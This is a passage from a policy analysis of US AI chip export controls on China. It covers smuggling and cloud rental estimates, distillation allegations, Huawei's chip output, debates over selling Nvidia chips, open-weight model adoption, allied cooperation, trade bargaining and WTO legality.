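Much of the evidence for smuggling comes from trade statistics that don't match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. The gap with Taiwan is partly innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went. The customs category also includes ordinary servers.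 But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are so expensive.

Rented computing is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. It also gives a figure of 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, and applying Epoch AI's 72% US share to that total would put 14.4 million in the United States. If the rented computing is added to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China, the United States would have about 4 times as much as China using the lowest rental estimate and 1.2 times as much using the highest.

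The true amount is probably nearer the bottom of that range. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post article, forecasts 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out a few weeks before the remote access rule. The US government did not have a good count either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips legally.

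The Megaspeed case combined several of these problems. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the Singapore company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the entity list on November 23. If a company could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips before officials decided how to treat it, the results up to 2026 reflect weak enforcement as much as the rules.

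Stockpiles also delay the effects of export controls. DeepSeek's H800s kept working after the government stopped sales, and a chip bought in 2023 can still run experiments in 2026. A restriction therefore affects a developer most when it needs a larger cluster than it already owns. Moonshot seems to have reached that point with K4.

### Distillation and the missing comparison

Chinese developers may also have caught up partly by learning from American models. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to train on Claude's answers, according to The Next Web. Kratsios gave no evidence for his claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have helped only with the last stages of training. Moonshot may have had longer to use older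 models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results in cyberattacks. This is plausible because American developers block many such requests, so a company copying their models would collect few good examples. If so, Chinese models may look closest to the frontier in the skills that are easiest to copy. A lag of seven months would then overstate China's ability to train frontier models independently.

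The biggest problem is that nobody can observe how China would have done without controls. Epoch AI's measurements of the lag start in 2023, after the first rule, so they don't allow a before-and-after comparison. Money is another possible reason for the compute gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese firms would surely have bought more Nvidia chips if they could, but perhaps not nearly as many as the American firms.

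### Which findings separate the readings?

A lag of several months fits both readings, since the controls could have delayed a capability or slowed training. The lag might also have existed without any controls. K3's successful break-in counts against the controls on both readings, because a Chinese company trained the model. The result would distinguish between the readings better if China had downloaded an equally good American model and could not train one itself.

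The hardware findings distinguish the two aims more clearly. Huawei's small output, the flat training runs of 2025 and Moonshot's cancelled deal all count as successes if the aim is to limit training capacity. They matter little if the aim is to keep China from having a model that can break into networks, because China has one.

These results show how well the controls worked, but they are weak evidence of what officials wanted, because a policy can fail at its real aim. The officials' response to K3 is slightly better evidence. BIS could do nothing about the copies once Moonshot had published the weights, but it could still restrict the chips for K4, and it did so in November.

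## Why do some critics reject both aims?

Some critics argue that the controls would have the wrong aim even if they worked perfectly, because Washington should care more about whose chips Chinese developers buy or whose models the rest of the world uses. Others doubt that the United States can sustain the controls without more help from its allies, object that it trades them for minerals, or question whether security law should hold back a whole country's AI industry. Some of these critics want to sell China more chips, while others would add controls that BIS has never tried.

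### Would selling chips hold China back?

On July 15, 2025, a day after Nvidia announced that it would resume sales of the H20 to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision on CNBC. Rabello reported in *Lutnick* (2025) that he wanted to sell enough chips for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that goes with them. China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. According to Quartz, Lutnick said that China was quite capable of building its own chips and that the United States should stay one step ahead so that China would keep buying. In *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025), Lowe reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, also opposed selling the best chips but wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei.

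The argument depends heavily on software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of code. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. If they can't, thousands of engineers have to find and fix the problems in Huawei's software, which makes its chips easier for everyone else to use. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* calls Huawei the main beneficiary of the controls, because they protected it from foreign competition while Chinese demand grew.

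Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made this case to the Trump administration. In a report that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia warned that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, and that Huawei could meet global demand. Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025, while Lutnick had told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced ones. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, so Nvidia was closer on the number of chips. But many of those chips reportedly contained processors made in Taiwan, so the total overstates what China could make on its own.

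Huawei still relies on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and breaks them down by the memory they use:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, of a slower type |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from a stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
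| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The 950 compares better at running models. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000.

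Huawei's 2026 chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. These figures make Nvidia's own warning look weak. Lennart Heim, a researcher quoted in The Wire China, says there are good arguments against export controls but does not think Huawei's ability to supply the world is one of them. Nvidia had also pointed to a reported stockpile of two to three million Huawei chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and diverted illegally. Heim asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many itself.

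Selling China a million H200s, each about equal to an H100 in arithmetic, would also give it more computing power than everything Huawei makes in 2026. Chinese developers would have more computing power than before even if Huawei lost every customer as a result. Huawei would probably lose few, because it cannot fill the orders it has. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up. For now, Huawei's output depends more on memory supply and factory capacity than on demand.

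Supporters of sales can answer that the benefit comes later. A company with guaranteed customers can invest in factories that will open in 2030, and competition from Nvidia would make that investment riskier. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, largely because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. Someone who accepts the dependence argument could therefore support selling chips while withholding the machines. The Trump administration has roughly followed this approach since January 2026, although its November rule on rented chips departed from it.

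### Does Beijing want to be dependent?

China's government has not cooperated with the plan. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting and pushed harder to move companies off American chips. The word is loaded in China, where British merchants sold opium in the 19th century. According to The Wire China, Beijing kept Nvidia out of the market even after Trump cleared the way for the H200. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already noted that keeping China dependent on American technology does not fit China's goal of ending that dependence.

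Critics reply that the controls caused this attitude, because no sensible buyer relies on a supplier that may be cut off. They are partly right, but China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad chip controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects Chinese governments at every level to keep supporting high-tech industries even if economic growth is weak. The controls probably made Chinese companies much more willing to buy domestic chips but did little to change what Beijing wanted.

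By June 2026, Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate chip sales for Chinese AI servers, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives analysts' forecast in its title. Market share is a poor measure of computing power, though. If Nvidia sells nothing in China, Chinese chipmakers can have 90% of the market with weak chips and long waiting lists, while developers rent Nvidia's chips abroad.

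Chinese dependence on American chips is also useful to Washington only if Washington is prepared to cut off the supply in a crisis. Beijing knows this, so it has more reason to avoid dependence the more leverage Washington would gain. A cutoff would stop only future deliveries, and losing those matters most if Chinese developers have to keep training larger models. The argument for selling chips to create dependence therefore relies on much the same assumption as the argument for withholding them.

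In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) disputed Lutnick's description of the chips, telling him that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could make. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter in which former officials and other security specialists called the H20 a "potent accelerator" of Chinese frontier AI.

In August, the House Select Committee on the CCP proposed a compromise. The United States would sell China only chips slightly better than the best that China could produce in large numbers, and would hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. The first condition would preserve China's dependence on American chips, and the second would limit training. But the two conflict if China is already over the limit, as it probably is. China has about 14% as much computing power as the United States,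 according to estimates of where AI chips have gone since 2022. A strictly applied cap would therefore stop all sales and end the dependence that the committee wanted to prolong.

### Is it more important whose models the world uses?

Other critics think Washington pays too much attention to chips and to the best models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the country whose models others build their software on will collect the profits and have lasting influence over security and technical standards. Few governments, universities or startups can train a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones, so they adapt free models to their own languages and laws. Over the past year, Chinese models overtook American ones on Hugging Face, accounting for 41% of downloads. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's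 Qwen models.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published by a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how this could reinforce itself. Low prices and open weights attract users, the users help improve the models, and better models attract more users. The paper concludes that openness lets Chinese labs work close to the frontier despite a severe shortage of computing power. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that America's strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

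If these critics are right, the United States could keep its best capabilities from China, stay a year ahead in training, and still lose much of the world market. For example, a hospital in Indonesia that needs software to summarize patient records may not need the strongest model and may prefer a free one that handles Indonesian well and runs on the hospital's own servers.

However, downloads are a poor measure of this kind of leadership, and Just Security acknowledges that they do not translate directly into products or revenue. The number of variants is also a poor measure because adapting a model is so cheap. A free model also does not tie its users to China. If the hospital runs Qwen on servers rented from Amazon, it pays Amazon, and it can switch when somebody releases a better model. Influence over technical standards would last longer, but a company that wants to keep it still has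 to train good new models.

Chinese laboratories may also be publishing weights partly because they lack chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing's support for open weights helps offset a computing deficit, which leading Chinese AI founders estimate leaves the country about two years behind. Moonshot's release of K3, for example, let other companies supply the chips to run it. This makes the adoption argument harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the controls helped cause the Chinese releases that now compete with American models.

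Chinese developers may not keep releasing their models openly. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving toward a system in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. But as Webster notes, observers have predicted a Chinese turn toward closed models since January 2025, and developers have kept releasing open ones.

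The adoption and dependence arguments can support each other. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can optimize their hardware for open models, so a popular Chinese model could eventually help Huawei sell chips abroad. That would worry both Sacks and Just Security, but they want different policies. Just Security's priorities are immigration, research funding, universities and alliances, none of which requires selling Nvidia's chips to China.

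### Can the United States do this without its allies?

A few months after the October 2022 rule, CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), an excerpt from a Foreign Affairs article, argued that countries can't easily use their place in a supply chain as a weapon. Advanced chips need Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese factories, and each of those governments has companies that want to sell to China. The article questioned many people's assumption that the United States could use its strong position in chip design and machinery the way it uses the dollar system, which it can shut foreign banks out of.

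Early coverage of the controls was much more confident. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares them with the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, quotes descriptions of US sanctions as a "lethal blow" that had left Huawei "crippled". Yet in 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Chatham House cites as an example of the failure of export controls on 5G technology. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had a standing committee, CoCom, to agree on what to withhold, and still quarreled over it constantly. They also had far less trade with the Soviet Union to lose than they now have with China.

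In April 2026, Chatham House objected more to the inconsistency of US policy. In little more than a year, Washington had issued the Diffusion Rule, dropped it, and allowed H200 sales with a 25% tariff, while Congress worked on a bill to make companies verify where their chips are. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan factories years ahead and cannot know which policy will apply when the factories open. Chatham House also sees the growth of national AI projects as a sign that countries are wary of relying on American technology.

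The November 2026 rule gave foreign governments new reasons to be annoyed. Stan explains that companies with headquarters in the United States can ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries without the new license if they file monthly reports. A Singaporean company therefore faces a license requirement that an American competitor in the same city can avoid. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and further license requirements. Washington is asking these governments to help find smuggled chips while treating their companies less favorably than its own.

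The controls also reduce American companies' sales. An article in Lawfare cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls had reduced the market value of US companies by more than $150 billion and that Chinese customers had turned to other suppliers. Companies with a smaller market tend to spend less on research, so the controls could weaken the industry whose lead they are supposed to protect. This seems a minor problem while Nvidia can sell nearly every AI chip it makes, but it would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

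Leaks and costs do not show that the controls are useless. The amount of smuggling is a serious failure of enforcement, but it also suggests how much more China might have bought without the controls. The controls have also become less unilateral. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how the Biden administration negotiated restrictions with allies that are central to the chip industry. If the United States cannot enforce the rules alone, the obvious remedy is for more countries to help.

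Chatham House reaches roughly that conclusion. It wants the United States and its partners to set computing thresholds for training, restrict what users can ask of powerful models and how often, and check the identities of cloud customers. These measures would be much more intrusive than BIS's rules. The Lawfare article also calls for stricter controls, along with government support for American industry. On this point, both are closer to the officials they criticize than to Huang.

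Policymakers in Washington also disagree about what is feasible. CEPA's *US Chips and China* reports that the White House thinks it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still considers denial possible.

### What is a control worth in a trade deal?

BIS can give a technical reason for a limit on TPP. But if officials change the limit to get something in a trade negotiation, the new limit depends on what the other side offers. Critics who make this argument think it is a mistake to look for a technical target at all.

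The H20 is their best example. In the interview where he talked about addiction, Lutnick said the administration had linked the renewed sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025). China dominates the supply of these magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and many weapons. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports Lutnick's view that the United States had to resume chip sales to restart Chinese shipments.

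Lutnick's two explanations do not fit together well. If selling the H20 benefits the United States by keeping China dependent, China should need persuading to buy it, but allowing the sale in exchange for magnets implies that the United States is giving up something valuable. Phenomenal World (2025) took the reversal as a sign that the administration's whole theory of competition with China was changing. It noted that as recently as that March, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware.

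Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced a framework for tariff reductions worth $30 billion, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce until January 10, 2027. Chip controls remained unresolved. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls. In it, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains from the talks and says the United States gained nothing strategically.

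China may have the better position in such trades because it can more easily take back what it gives. If the United States ships 100,000 chips in return for a year of magnets, China can stop shipping magnets the following year and keep using the chips. According to AsiaOne, China's rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, and a former Chinese diplomat said that Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step.

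The November rule is evidence against the view that the White House sees chips only as something to trade. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi, when a White House with that view would have had good reason to wait. But the rule could also give Washington something new to offer before the truce expires. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus the two leaders had reached. So Beijing treats the controls as part of the trade relationship, even if the officials who wrote the rule did not.

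A control can have a security purpose even if a government later trades it away. Governments negotiate over missiles too, and the controls are useful in talks only because losing the chips hurts China. But a negotiator would need to know how much a chip would help China before deciding how many magnets to ask for in return, and that is disputed. Sacks considered the H20 obsolete, while the July letter argued that it could speed up Chinese frontier AI. CEPA points out that the Supreme Court has limited the president's power to impose sweeping tariffs, which may force the White House to reconsider how it uses export controls. If it uses them more in negotiations, their thresholds will be an even less reliable guide to what officials fear.

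### Is a general lead a legitimate security aim?

China's government rejects the controls on principle. The day after BIS announced the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). Guo said the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. He also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American rules for trade between China and other countries.

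Some American analysts share part of this complaint. The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning it would protect few technologies, but strictly. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard has gradually grown to include large parts of the chip and computing industries. The article that CNAS excerpted similarly said in 2023 that Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead practically erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips.

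The legal question depends on which law applies. In American law, the Export Control Reform Act explicitly mentions technological leadership. International trade law is more restrictive. In December 2022, China brought a complaint about that October's controls to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's main treaty on goods, the GATT, prohibits most export restrictions, but Article XXI lets a government do what it considers necessary for its "essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and an emergency in international relations.

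A control meant to keep chips from weapons laboratories fits that exception fairly well, but one meant to keep a country's whole AI industry a year behind is harder to fit, unless the US government can show that the industry indirectly supplies the military or that relations with China amount to an emergency. The government has long maintained that each country decides such matters for itself. WTO panels have rejected that position since 2019, including in a December 2022 ruling against American steel tariffs. China is still unlikely to get a binding decision, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has not functioned since 2019.

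BIS can answer the charge that it restricts too much by citing military-civil fusion. That answer is stronger for physical chips, which can be moved anywhere, than for rented computing, where the operator can at least see who the customer is. BIS exempted recommender systems from the November rule, so it can separate out some civilian uses.

China has its own interests in this dispute. It restricts its own exports of critical minerals and, if Cheung and Wang are right, may soon keep its most sensitive AI models at home. That does not make its objection wrong, and the objection may carry more weight in Brazil or Singapore, whose companies now need American permission to buy chips. A narrower purpose could also suit allies whose export laws are tied to weapons. It would probably not satisfy China, which objected to the controls in November without saying what kind it would accept.
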